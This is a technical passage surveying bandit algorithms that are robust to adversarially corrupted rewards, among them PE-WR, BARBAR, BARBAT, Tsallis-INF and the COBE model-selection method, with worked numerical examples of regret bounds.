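up to double logarithms, for every C up to √T/(m₀ log T). For PE-WR it is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms.

### One fixed guess

Now run ordinary elimination with widened intervals and give it Ĉ = √(T/K) from beginning to end. There are two cases:

- If C ≤ √(T/K), the guess is valid. The known-budget guarantee is √(KT log T) + KĈ, and KĈ = √(KT), so the regret is of order √(KT), up to a logarithm.
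- If C > √(T/K), the algorithm has no special protection. But regret cannot exceed T, and KC² is greater than K · T/K = T.

In both cases the regret is at most of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. The algorithm matches PE-WR's bound without using phases or shrinking guesses. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* includes this algorithm and describes its guarantee as "robust-or-not".

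The guarantee stays at √(KT) up to a corruption budget of √(T/K) and is trivial beyond it, so the quadratic term marks a threshold rather than a gradual worsening with C². The formula KC² happens to equal T at that threshold.

The term KC² exceeds √(KT) once C passes (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 27 on the news site. With a budget of 500, the fixed guess guarantees regret of order 1,400, while PE-WR's bound is 500,000. The fixed guess has the stronger guarantee for budgets between 27 and 707. The paper describes the two bounds as having the same order, which is true if both are written as √(KT) + KC².

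The proof of Bogunovic and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because in their analysis shrinking the guess adds a term to the bound without reducing any other. They bound the total regret due to the guesses by replacing each guess with the cap, which gives a total of order √(dT). A learner that kept its guess at the cap throughout would have the same bound on that regret. Every epoch would also be safe for every C that the theorem covers, so the C² term would disappear.

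With the printed constants and d = 2, the guess never drops below its cap unless the horizon exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁶ rounds. At a million rounds, the cap is about 0.36, so the theorem doesn't cover even one false click.

For linear bandits, Liu and colleagues give the fixed-guess argument in an appendix. They set the guess Ĉ to √T. If C is at most √T, the guess is valid and the regret is of order √T for a fixed dimension. If C is larger, the regret is at most T, which is less than C².

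He and colleagues prove a version for CW-OFUL with explicit dependence on d. If C ≤ Ĉ, the regret is of order d√T + dĈ, up to logarithms. Setting Ĉ = √T gives the d√T bound from the last section. By the argument of Liu and colleagues, the regret is then at most of order d√T + C² for every C.

K arms are K perpendicular actions, so the guesses √(T/K) and √T are different choices on the same trade-off. With 100 arms and a million rounds, the guess √(T/K) is 100 and the clean regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants. CW-OFUL with a guess of √T withstands a budget of 1,000, but its clean regret is about 100,000. Elimination with a guess of 1,000 makes the same trade-off.

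A learner that knows the corruption budget C has regret of order √(KT) + KC. When C is at most √(T/K), KC is no larger than √(KT), so not knowing C raises regret by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Well above that threshold, the increase is large, as the earlier example with 2,800 false clicks showed.

### Exchanging clean regret for robustness

If the fixed guess Ĉ is larger than √(T/K), the clean regret is about KĈ, and the learner withstands any corruption budget up to Ĉ. If a clean regret of R is acceptable, Ĉ can therefore be set to R/K.

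An algorithm with clean regret R cannot have a breakdown budget of higher order than R/K because, as the last section explained, an adversary with a budget of that order can make its regret linear. He et al. reach the same conclusion for linear bandits, with R/d in place of R/K. They show that CW-OFUL, when its guess of the corruption budget is R/d, has the largest possible breakdown budget, up to logarithmic factors, among all algorithms with the same worst-case clean regret R. This holds for any R from d√T upwards.

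*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* leaves open whether algorithms with regret T^α + C^(1/α) exist for α above 1/2. For a fixed number of arms, an algorithm can achieve this by guessing a corruption budget of T^α. If C is at most T^α, the regret is of order T^α. If C is larger, C^(1/α) exceeds T, and the bound holds because regret is at most of order T.

The table gives the trade-off for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the column for a few arms, K counts as a constant.

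| Clean regret | As a power of T | Corruption term | Breakdown budget, a few arms | Breakdown budget, 10 arms | Breakdown budget, 100 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | T^(1/2) | C² | 1,000 | not achievable | not achievable |
| 10,000 | T^(2/3) | C^(3/2) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 31,600 | T^(3/4) | C^(4/3) | 31,600 | 3,160 | 316 |

The entries marked "not achievable" reflect the clean benchmark √(KT), which is about 3,160 for 10 arms and 10,000 for 100 arms. For a linear bandit, the breakdown budget is the clean regret divided by d, if the clean regret is at least d√T.

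Constants change these figures noticeably. On the news site, where the gap is 0.1, widened elimination can use a guess of about 3,300 with a clean regret of 10,000, and about 12,800 with a clean regret of 31,600. It cannot achieve a clean regret of 1,000, because even plain elimination, which makes no allowance for corruption, loses about 1,100 clicks.

The site doesn't need to know C, but it still has to choose a guess by deciding how large an attack it wants to withstand.

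### What the phases add in practice

Shrinking the guess doesn't improve the guarantee, so any benefit has to show up in actual performance. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, PE-WR should do better in practice than the fixed guess, especially when there is little corruption, because a smaller guess lets the learner drop inferior arms sooner.

On the news site, the benefit is negligible. With the chance allowance used in the earlier examples, PE-WR drops headline B at the end of the phase with 16,384 showings. By then it has shown B 32,767 times in all, for a clean regret of about 3,280. Elimination with a fixed guess of 707 drops B after about 33,300 showings, for a clean regret of about 3,330. PE-WR loses most of what it gains from the smaller guess because it discards data from earlier phases.

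The smaller guess also makes PE-WR easier to attack. An attacker can wait for the phase with 2,048 showings of each headline, when the guess has fallen to 128, and remove headline A with about 940 false clicks. Removing A from the fixed-guess algorithm takes about 2,060. A fixed guess of 273 would withstand as many false clicks as PE-WR does, with a clean regret of only about 2,050.

Over 100 million visitors, PE-WR does have lower clean regret than a fixed guess of √(T/K), about 13,100 against 19,500. But about 7,300 false clicks are enough to remove A under PE-WR, compared with 17,200 under the fixed guess. A smaller fixed guess, about 2,800, would again match PE-WR's robustness with lower clean regret, about 9,400. These figures are for one gap and two arms, so they don't rule out problems where the phases help.

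The simulations in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* use 10 arms that pay 0 or 1, with means from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Each run lasts 200,000 rounds, with 10 runs per setting and budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. The adversary follows the attack strategy of Jun and colleagues until its budget runs out. The results were as follows:

- Without corruption, PE-WR had lower regret than elimination with the fixed guess √(T/K), which is about 141 here.
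- With a budget of 6,000, the algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues designed for the weak adversary did poorly compared with PE-WR, and with 9,000 it failed.
- With a budget of 9,000, only algorithms that choose among several guesses by model selection (described later) kept their regret sublinear.

The first result supports the claim that shrinking guesses help on clean data, at least with 10 arms. The results under attack are harder to interpret because all three non-zero budgets are far above 141. At 3,000, the term KC² is already 90 million in a run of 200,000 rounds. The theory does not cover PE-WR at these budgets, so PE-WR's performance at 6,000 is evidence about one attack strategy, not the worst case. The main experiments include no budget between 0 and 3,000, where the guarantees apply.

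Bogunovic and colleagues simulated a linear bandit with d = 5, 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 150, and repeated each experiment 10 times. They compared Robust Phased Elimination for an unknown budget with Thompson sampling, LinUCB (an optimistic algorithm similar to OFUL) and a version of Robust Phased Elimination that ignores corruption. The theorem's constants would have capped the algorithm's guess of the budget at about 0.04, so they adjusted the algorithm for practical use.

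The adversary attacked Robust Phased Elimination from the first epoch with a guess below 150, and the other algorithms from the first round. Attacking Robust Phased Elimination at the start would have wasted the budget, because its early guesses are large. One attack reversed the sign of the expected rewards. Another lowered the reward to −1 whenever the learner played one of the three or five best remaining actions.

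By the end of the runs, all the algorithms had similar average regret, but they differed in how much their regret varied between runs. LinUCB and Thompson sampling did well when the attack failed and badly when it succeeded, and in their worst two runs out of 10 the regret was visibly linear. The regret of Robust Phased Elimination levelled off even in its worst two runs. A further experiment with 40 runs gave similar results for the worst four. Bogunovic and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is more reliable with high probability, but that better performance over a finite horizon may be possible.

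## Finite-armed bandits when the adversary cannot see the action

Against a weak adversary, a randomised learner can limit the effect of false rewards without knowing how many to expect. Lykouris and colleagues do this by running copies of an elimination algorithm at different speeds, and Gupta and colleagues by playing each arm at a rate that depends on its estimated gap. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) uses a formula that never sets an arm's probability to zero. All three define the budget by the worst-arm measure C∞.

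### A race between fast and slow layers

Suppose first that the learner knows C∞. It runs two copies of arm elimination, and in each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise. On average, at most one unit of corruption reaches the slow copy. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units reach it. The slow copy therefore only needs to widen its confidence intervals by a small logarithmic amount, however large C∞ is. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

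If C∞ is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, called layers. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). (Layer 1 takes the small probability left over.)
2. Among the arms that this layer has not dropped, play the one it has played least, and update only this layer's averages.
3. Drop arms by the usual rule, with radius √(L/n) + L/n, where L is of order log(KT/δ).
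4. If the layer drops an arm, drop it from all faster layers as well. If the drawn layer has no arms left, play one from the fastest layer that still has some.

The radius has the same form in every layer, and the algorithm uses no guess of C∞. Any layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C∞ receives at most about one unit of corruption, so it is safe.

Each layer must learn separately which arm is best, which raises the clean regret. On the news site with no attacker, layers 1 to 5 each lose about 1,100 clicks before they drop headline B. The slower layers don't drop it within a million visitors and together lose about 1,600 clicks. The total is about 7,100, compared with 1,100 for plain elimination. In the general bound, this repeated learning adds a second factor of log T.

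Now suppose an attacker falsifies the first 3,000 visits, so that A never gets a click and B always does. A fifth of the honest results already look like this, so the attack uses about 2,400 units. With δ = 1%, this typically makes layers 1 to 3 drop A, after which they show only B. Layer 4 has received only about 190 false results, too few to drop A. It needs about 12,000 showings of each headline to outweigh them and tell the headlines apart. Since the site uses layer 4 for one visitor in 16, this takes about 390,000 visitors. Layer 4 then drops B, which leaves layers 1 to 3 empty, and the site goes back to showing A almost all the time. By then it has lost about 37,000 clicks. Plain elimination would have lost nearly 100,000 by the end.

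This delay is the reason the budget multiplies the clean regret. A safe layer needs about log T / Δ² plays of an inferior arm before it can drop it. The learner uses that layer about once every C∞ rounds and divides its plays among up to K arms. The inferior arm can therefore stay in the faster layers for about KC∞ log T / Δ² rounds, and those layers may play it in nearly all of them. Each play loses Δ, so the arm can contribute about

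KC∞ log T / Δ

to the regret. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't cancel here as it did for a known budget, because the factor C∞ comes from how rarely the learner uses the safe layer.

Their theorem sums this contribution over all inferior arms, with another logarithm for the high-probability guarantee. If the gaps are equal, the sum counts the same rounds once per arm, which overstates the loss by a factor of about K.

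### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replace the product with a sum. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, which is short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm, and it estimates every arm afresh in each epoch. Epoch m works as follows:

1. Take each arm's estimated gap Δ̂ᵢ from the previous epoch. (In the first epoch, every estimate is 1.)
2. Set nᵢ = λ/Δ̂ᵢ² for each arm, where λ is a constant times a logarithm. The epoch lasts N = Σ nᵢ rounds.
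3. In each round, play arm i with probability nᵢ/N.
4. Divide each arm's total reward in this epoch by nᵢ to get its new average.
5. Take the largest value of (average − Δ̂ᵢ/16) over all arms as the benchmark. The new estimated gap is the benchmark minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

In each epoch, an arm that looks clearly worse gets only about λ plays, while the arm that looks best gets four times as many plays as it did in the previous epoch.

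An example adapted from Gupta and colleagues, with λ = 100 to keep the numbers small, shows what one corrupted epoch can do. Without corruption, one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary does nothing until epoch 5, then sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout that epoch. A weak adversary has to do this in all 26,500 rounds of the epoch, which uses 26,500 units of corruption.

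| Epoch | Plays of the good arm | Plays of each bad arm | Rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,400 | 103 | 7,300 | 930 |
| 5, corrupted | 25,600 | 102 | 26,500 | 910 |
| 6, if epoch 5 had been clean | 102,400 | 101 | 103,300 | 910 |
| 6, after the corruption | 102,400 | 102,400 | 1,024,000 | 921,600 |
| 7, after the corruption | 409,600 | 100 | 410,500 | 900 |

The corrupted epoch causes no extra regret, because the learner fixed its probabilities before the epoch began. When it ends, all ten averages are 0, so every estimated gap falls to the minimum, 1/32. The learner then plays all ten arms equally often in epoch 6, which lasts ten times as long as it otherwise would and incurs regret of about 35 times the corruption. Epoch 6 also supplies enough uncorrupted data for the learner to recover completely by epoch 7.

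The proof that the loss is never much worse uses the same quantities. Corruption of C_m in epoch m moves an average by at most about 2C_m/N_m. If an arm's gap is much larger than this, the arm still looks inferior and the learner rarely plays it. Otherwise, the learner may play the arm up to λ4^m times in the next epoch, which is at most 4N_m, and each play loses at most a constant times C_m/N_m. The loss is therefore of order C_m from one arm and KC_m from all K arms. With each later epoch, the effect of this corruption on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight and the number of plays grows by at most a factor of four, so the resulting loss at least halves.

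With high probability, the total regret is of order

KC∞ + Σ log T / Δᵢ,

up to another logarithm of K and log T. Gupta and colleagues compare this with the multi-layer bound for a hard problem in which every gap is √(K/T). BARBAR keeps regret near √(KT) for budgets up to √(T/K). The multi-layer bound is of order K^(3/2)C∞√T, so it is already worse after a constant amount of corruption.

BARBAR's printed constants are too large for the news site. With δ = 1%, λ is about 10,600, and the first three epochs take 446,000 visitors. All the estimated gaps are still at their minimum at that point, so BARBAR would show the two headlines equally often over the full million visitors. Its regret would be 50,000, the same as choosing each visitor's headline by coin toss.

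### Removing the factor K

In the example, all ten arms appear to give a reward of 0, so the learner wrongly treats them as equally good. A learner that knew the best mean was 1 would instead conclude that every arm looked bad and play each only about 100 times in epoch 6. Gupta and colleagues prove that the corruption term falls from KC∞ to C∞ if the learner knows the best mean, the smallest gap, or that all the corruption comes in one block at the start. They leave open whether a learner could achieve this without such information.

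Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, show that it can. Their algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length of each epoch in advance, at about Kλ4^(m−1) rounds, so the adversary can't lengthen it. Each inferior arm still gets about λ/Δ̂ᵢ² plays, and the remaining rounds go to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

With λ held at 100 in the ten-arm example, epoch 5 now lasts 256,000 rounds. The 26,500 units of corruption that erased the good arm's rewards under BARBAR now lower its average reward only from 1 to about 0.9, and each bad arm gets about 125 plays in the next epoch. To erase the good arm's rewards for the whole epoch, the adversary needs 256,000 units. The regret in epoch 6 is then 921,600, as before, but this is only 3.6 times the corruption, so the extra factor of ten is gone.

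If chance makes the wrong arm look best, the extra rounds all go to that arm. Hu and Chen guard against this by reducing the permitted failure probability roughly fourfold in each epoch. The expected regret is of order

C∞ + Σ log T log(KT) / Δᵢ,

plus a term that depends on K and the smallest gap Δ but not on T. Hu and Chen cite concurrent work by Ghaffari and colleagues (2024) that also fixes the epoch lengths, but its clean term is K log² T / Δ. This can be much larger when only one arm is close to the best. BARBAT's constants are smaller than BARBAR's, but on the news site its regret would still be a little over 40,000.

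Hu and Chen leave the second factor of log T as an open problem for their method. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports regret of order log T + C∞, with a single logarithm, for the SAMBA algorithm. This form of the bound omits its dependence on K and the gaps.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin start from an algorithm for arbitrary rewards. Their learner uses no epochs or confidence intervals, and it works with losses, defined as 1 minus the reward. After playing arm i, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability it had assigned to that arm and adds the result to L̂ᵢ, the arm's estimated total loss. The other arms' estimates stay the same. These estimates are correct on average if the adversary fixes the losses before the learner draws an arm.

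The learner then chooses the probabilities wᵢ that maximise

−Σ wᵢL̂ᵢ + 2√t Σ √wᵢ.

The first sum alone would put all the probability on the arm with the smallest estimated loss. The second is the regulariser, which favours spreading the probability out. Up to scaling and a constant, it is the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, which gives the algorithm its name. Because the slope of √w is infinite at w = 0, no arm's probability ever reaches zero. The solution is

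wᵢ = t / (L̂ᵢ − z)²,

where the learner chooses z to make the probabilities add up to 1.

If the estimates were exact on the clean news site, the probability of showing B would be about 22% after 100 visitors, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.01% after a million. In the long run, this probability falls like 1/(Δ²t). Its sum over all rounds is about log T / Δ² showings of B, the same order as for UCB1.

An attack makes the learner switch to the wrong arm only temporarily. If an attacker adds 1,000 units to headline A's total loss, A's true advantage of 0.1 per visitor offsets this after about 10,000 visitors. During that time the site loses about 0.1 clicks per visitor, or 1,000 in all. This calculation ignores random errors in the estimates, but it shows why the loss can be of the same order as the corruption, whatever the gap between the arms.

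### The self-bounding step

The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. Let R be the expected regret on corrupted rewards, and let wₜ,ᵢ be the expected probability of arm i in round t. For any losses whatever, R is at most

Σₜ Σᵢ √wₜ,ᵢ / √t,

up to lower-order terms, where i runs over all arms except the best. On its own, this gives only a bound of order √(KT).

In a corrupted stochastic bandit, R is also at least

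Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢwₜ,ᵢ − 2C∞,

because the double sum is the regret on true rewards and corruption can change it by at most 2C∞. Now suppose there is no corruption and the gaps are fixed. For the upper bound to be as large as √T, the learner would have to keep playing inferior arms with constant probability. Those plays would make the regret proportional to T, which contradicts the upper bound. The learner must therefore play inferior arms less and less often. Zimmert and Seldin call this the self-bounding property of regret.

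To turn this into a rate, take any γ between 0 and 1 and write R as (1 + γ)R − γR. Apply the upper bound to the first part and the lower bound to the second. Since 1 + γ is at most 2, this gives

R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ (2√wₜ,ᵢ / √t − γΔᵢwₜ,ᵢ) + 2γC∞.

Each bracket is at most 1/(γΔᵢt), whatever the value of wₜ,ᵢ. Adding up 1/t over all rounds gives about log T. With S = Σ log T / Δᵢ, the bound becomes

R ≤ S/γ + 2γC∞.

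Without corruption, γ = 1 gives the usual logarithmic regret. If 2C∞ is larger than S, the best choice is γ = √(S/(2C∞)), which gives 2√(2SC∞). This is the term of order √(C∞ Σ log T / Δᵢ) mentioned earlier. The learner doesn't need to know C∞, because γ appears only in the proof.

The argument requires a unique best arm before corruption. The upper bound can leave out only one arm, and a second arm with a gap of zero would have no negative term to limit it. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that this requirement is a limitation of the proof. In their simulations with one inferior arm and the rest equally good, regret fell as they added good arms. According to Hu and Chen, an analysis by Jin and colleagues (2024) removes the requirement for finite-armed bandits. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) uses the same self-bounding argument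 to improve the regret bound under corruption.

Zimmert and Seldin also tested Tsallis-INF when all the arms' mean losses change together. The best arm's mean loss alternated between 1 − Δ and 0, the other arms were always worse by Δ, and each phase lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before. Over ten million rounds, UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. Since the gaps never change, the lower bound above holds here with no corruption term. The experiment is evidence of robustness to drifting rewards, but it doesn't test an attacker who tries to hide the best arm.

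### The bounds on true rewards

The multi-layer and Tsallis-INF bounds are on regret measured with corrupted rewards, while the BARBAR and BARBAT bounds are on regret measured with true rewards. Converting to true rewards does not change the order of the multi-layer bound but, as explained earlier, adds a term of order C∞ to the Tsallis-INF bound. The table omits constants and logarithms of K.

| Algorithm | Clean term | Corruption term on true rewards | Type of guarantee |
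|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer elimination | Σ log² T / Δᵢ | KC∞ Σ log² T / Δᵢ | high probability |
| BARBAR | Σ log² T / Δᵢ | KC∞ | high probability |
| BARBAT | Σ log² T / Δᵢ, plus a term independent of T | C∞ | expected |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T / Δᵢ | C∞ | expected |

Tsallis-INF matches the bound for a known budget, C∞ + Σ 1/Δᵢ, up to constants and logarithms. BARBAT does too, except for an additional term that doesn't depend on T. Gap-independent bounds also match those for a known budget. Zimmert and Seldin prove a regret bound of order √(KT) for any sequence of losses, which becomes √(KT) + C∞ when regret is measured on the true rewards. The corresponding bound against a strong adversary was √(KT) + KC².

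For the two-armed problem from the impossibility proof, with a gap of 1/2 and a million rounds, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem, with all its constants, gives a regret of at most about 840 without corruption. Against a weak adversary with a budget of 2,800, the bound is about 1,700 on corrupted rewards and 7,300 on true ones. A strong adversary differs only in choosing the corruption after seeing the action. With the same budget, it could cause the same algorithm an expected regret of nearly 200,000, because in at least 40% of runs the learner would play the hidden arm too few times to exhaust the budget.

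Tsallis-INF also has the most usable constants of the four. On the news site its clean bound is about 990 clicks, slightly below the 1,100 for UCB1. Hu and Chen object that such algorithms must solve an optimisation problem in every round. But for a finite-armed bandit the only unknown is z, and Zimmert and Seldin report that Newton's method finds it in very few steps.

BARBAT has a clearer advantage on a site that can update its algorithm only occasionally, since it changes its probabilities only between epochs. Hu and Chen extend it to a fixed number of updates, M. Their bound multiplies the corruption term by T^(1/(M+3)) and the clean term by at least T^(4/(M+3)), and both factors shrink as M grows. With ten updates over a million visitors, the first factor is about 3 and the second is at least 70.

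## Choosing among guessed budgets by model selection

Each algorithm in the last section needed its own proof that it works with an unknown budget. Model selection is a more general approach that takes an algorithm that works when given the budget, runs several copies with different guesses of the budget, and learns from the results which copy to use.

These copies are the base learners, and their guesses are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to T. A million rounds need only 21 of them. A second algorithm, the master, picks one base learner in each round, plays the arm it recommends, and passes the reward back to it. Some guess lies between C and 2C, so one of the base learners does nearly as well as an algorithm that is given C. The master has to find that learner without losing much reward while trying the others.

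### Why the best average is a poor guide

Suppose the news site has ten headlines. Headline A has a click rate of 60%, B has 50%, and the other eight have 10%. An attacker has tricked a base learner whose guessed budget is 64 into dropping A, so this learner now shows only B and earns 0.5 clicks per visitor.

Another base learner has a guess of 1,024, which is large enough to withstand the attack. Its confidence intervals are wide, so it shows all ten headlines equally often until each has been shown about 5,700 times. Over its first 57,000 visitors, it averages only 0.19 clicks per visitor. A master that favours the learner with the higher average will soon send this one very few visitors. If the master sends it one visitor in 100, the site needs 5.7 million visitors before the learner gets past this stage.

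Dividing each observed reward by the probability of choosing the learner, as Tsallis-INF does for arms, corrects for how seldom the master observes the learner's results. It doesn't solve the problem, because a base learner improves only with use, so one that is rarely chosen has learned little. Arms don't raise this difficulty, since an arm's mean reward stays the same however rarely the master plays it.

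### CORRAL and regret balancing

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a master algorithm, CORRAL, that treats the base learners as arms. It estimates each learner's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that learner. Whenever a learner's probability reaches a new low, CORRAL raises the learning rate for that learner, so a few good results quickly restore its probability.

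Let 1/ρ be the lowest probability that the best base learner ever receives. If its regret is c√T when it runs alone, it can rise to about c√(ρT) when the master uses it so rarely. The raised learning rate adds a negative term of about −ρ/η to the master's regret, where η is the initial learning rate. Ignoring logarithms, the two terms together satisfy

c√(ρT) − ρ/η ≤ ηc²T/4,

whatever ρ turns out to be. The rest of the master's regret is about M/η + ηT for M base learners. With η = 1/√T, the total is of order (M + c²)√T. A master that knew c could set η = 1/(c√T) and avoid squaring it, but here c depends on the unknown budget.

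Regret balancing, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan introduced in 2020, uses a bound on each base learner's regret after n rounds of use. The master always uses the learner whose bound is currently smallest, which keeps the bounds roughly equal. If every bound is true, the total regret with M learners is at most about M times the best learner's bound. Later versions handle false bounds by dropping a learner when its rewards are too low to be consistent with its bound.

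Corruption makes these bounds large. If the adversary can spend its whole budget on the rounds of one learner, a learner that guesses a budget of 100,000 needs a regret bound of at least 100,000 from its first round. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) point out in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* that earlier balancing methods have this problem when they choose the base learner by a deterministic rule. Their own method solves it by choosing the learner at random.

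### BASIC and the test for a wrong guess

If the master uses base learner i with a fixed probability αᵢ, only about αᵢC∞ of a weak adversary's corruption falls in that learner's rounds. A learner designed for a total budget of 2^i therefore needs to tolerate only about αᵢ2^i.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues is COBE, short for "COrruption-robustness through Balancing and Elimination". It accepts any base learner whose regret after n rounds is, with high probability, at most

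√(β₁n) + β₂θ + β₃

as long as the corruption it has received is at most θ. For elimination with widened intervals, β₁ and β₂ are both of order K, up to logarithms. COBE repeatedly calls a subroutine, BASIC, which works as follows when corruption is at most 1 per round:

1. Start a base learner for each of the guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1) and so on, up to about T.
2. Use learner i with probability αᵢ = 2^(k−i−1) for i above k. Learner k gets the remaining probability, just over one half.
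3. Run learner i with θᵢ = 1.25αᵢ2^i + 21 log(T/δ) as its known budget.
4. In each round, draw a learner, play the arm it recommends and update only that learner.
5. Stop as soon as the rewards show that the smallest guess is too small.

COBE's first guess, 2^k, is near √T, since clean regret is already of that order and smaller guesses wouldn't improve the worst-case rate. With a million rounds, and ignoring the β constants, the first guess is 1,024. BASIC uses the learner with a guess of 2,048 a quarter of the time, the one with 4,096 an eighth of the time, and the one with 1,048,576 once in 2,048 rounds. The product αᵢ2^i is 512 in each case, so with δ = 1%, all eleven learners run with almost the same θ, about 1,030. They differ only in how often the master uses them, like the layers of the multi-layer algorithm.

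The test in step 5 compares every pair of learners. Let Gᵢ be the total reward that learner i has collected, so that Gᵢ/αᵢ estimates what it would have collected if the master had used it in every round. Let Bᵢ be its regret bound for the rounds it has had. BASIC stops in round t if, for some i < j,

Gᵢ/αᵢ + Bᵢ/αᵢ < Gⱼ/αⱼ − 8(√(t log(T/δ)/αⱼ) + (log(T/δ) + θⱼ)/αⱼ).

If learner i's guess is valid, adding its regret bound brings the left side up to roughly the best arm's total. Learner j can exceed that total only through chance and corruption, which the subtracted term covers. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BASIC never stops while the corruption so far is at most 2^k, so if it does stop, the smallest guess, 2^k, must be too low. COBE then restarts BASIC with new base learners and 2^(k+1) as the smallest guess.

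The test also limits the damage before BASIC stops, because while BASIC is running, no misled learner can have done much worse than the learners whose guesses are valid.

### Why the bound is additive

Suppose the budget is larger than 2^k, and let 2^i be the smallest valid guess, which is less than 2C∞. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the βs, the regret in one run of BASIC has three parts:

- The base learners' own regret bounds add up to √T + 2^k.
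- The test can miss a shortfall of about √(T/αᵢ) due to chance.
- It can also miss a shortfall of about θᵢ/αᵢ, the allowance for corruption.

The last part is roughly 2^i, which is of order C∞. In the second part, T/αᵢ is 2T·2^i/2^k. Since 2^k is at least √T, this is at most of order √T·C∞. The square root of T/αᵢ is therefore at most of order the geometric mean of √T and C∞, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

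The smallest guess never rises past the first valid one, so COBE restarts at most about log T times. Its total regret is of order

√(β₁T) + β₂C∞ + β₂ + β₃,

up to logarithms. This is the guarantee of a base learner that knows the budget. For example, if C∞ is 5,000 over a million rounds, the first valid guess is 8,192. COBE reaches it after at most three restarts, and the bound is of order 6,000, ignoring constants.

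The printed constants are too large for the news site. Suppose the learner with a guess of 1,024 shows only B, while the learner with a guess of 8,192, which the master uses in one round in 16, shows only A. The difference between their estimated totals grows by 0.1 clicks per visitor. But after t visitors the allowance for chance alone is about 137√t, so the test would need about 1.9 million visitors to detect the mistake.

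Tsallis-INF already has the same rate for finite-armed bandits, with much better constants. COBE's advantage is that it also applies to other problems, but it inherits any weakness of its base learner. Wei and colleagues give an example for OFUL, the optimistic linear algorithm, with its confidence region widened by any amount. The problem has one feature, and the true parameter is 1. For the first 100 rounds, the available actions are 1 and −1, and the adversary reverses every reward, using 200 units of corruption. OFUL then estimates a negative parameter and chooses actions with the wrong sign. Widening the region doesn't help, because it stays symmetric around the estimate. In later rounds the actions are 0.01 and −0.01, which give so little information that the estimate stays negative for about a million rounds. The regret is about 20,000, of order √(C∞T), and no master could reduce it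 by choosing among such learners. With CW-OFUL as the base learner, COBE's bound is d√T + dC∞, up to logarithms.

### A version that uses the gaps

COBE's regret bound stays at order √T even when the gap is large and each base learner would have only logarithmic regret if run alone. Its test must allow for chance variation of order √t, so a misled base learner can incur about √T regret before the master algorithm detects the problem. G-COBE, the gap-dependent version, avoids this by using the base learners to identify the best arm and then testing that arm directly.

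1. Run BASIC for a number of rounds of order 4^k, and note the arm that the learner with the smallest guess plays most often. If 2^k is larger than a suitable multiple of 1/Δ + C∞, this is the best arm with high probability.
2. If BASIC finishes without stopping early, play that arm with probability 1 − p. With probability p, use a copy of COBE that can choose any arm except this one.
3. Keep an estimate Δ̂ of how much better the chosen arm is than the copy of COBE. If the rewards contradict it, raise or lower Δ̂ by a factor of 1.25 and start a new epoch.
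4. If Δ̂ falls below its starting value, return to step 1 with k + 1.

In an epoch of at most M rounds, p is of order 1/(MΔ̂²), so the copy of COBE runs for about 1/Δ̂² rounds, however long the epoch is. If Δ̂ is accurate, the loss in those rounds is about 1/Δ̂. The number of epochs is at most of order log² T, so G-COBE can keep testing the chosen arm until the end without the loss growing like √T. If 2^k reaches the order of √T, G-COBE stops looking for a large gap and runs ordinary COBE for the remaining rounds.

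The regret is of order min(√T, 1/Δ) + C∞, up to logarithms and the β constants. The proof requires a unique best arm and the same set of available actions in every round. The constant multiplying 1/Δ is at least 5.9 million for a million rounds and δ = 1%, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the news site.

### Where the proof needs a weak adversary

The proof of COBE uses the order of moves in two places. One is the claim that learner i receives only its share of the corruption. Let cₜ be the largest change to any arm's expected reward in round t. Wei and colleagues show that, with high probability, the sum of cₜ over the rounds in which the master uses learner i is at most

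1.25αᵢC∞ + 21 log(T/δ).

This is the θᵢ that BASIC gives to a learner with a guess of C∞. As in Gupta and colleagues' proof, the concentration inequality requires the adversary to fix cₜ before the draw, which here is the master's draw of a learner.

A strong adversary sees the arm and can often tell from it which learner the master has drawn, so it can save its budget for one learner's rounds. Suppose C is 5,000 and the master uses the learner with a guess of 8,192 in one round in 16. About 310 units from a weak adversary would reach this learner, well within its θ of about 1,030, but a strong adversary could direct all 5,000 units at it.

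The other place is the comparison between learners. The proof sums the corrupted rewards that the best arm would have given in learner i's rounds, divides by αᵢ, and uses the result to estimate that arm's total over all rounds. This estimate is accurate only if the adversary sets those rewards before the draw. If learner i is drawn with probability αᵢ = 1/16, an adversary that can act after the draw shifts the estimate by 16 when it changes one reward by 1 in one of that learner's rounds.

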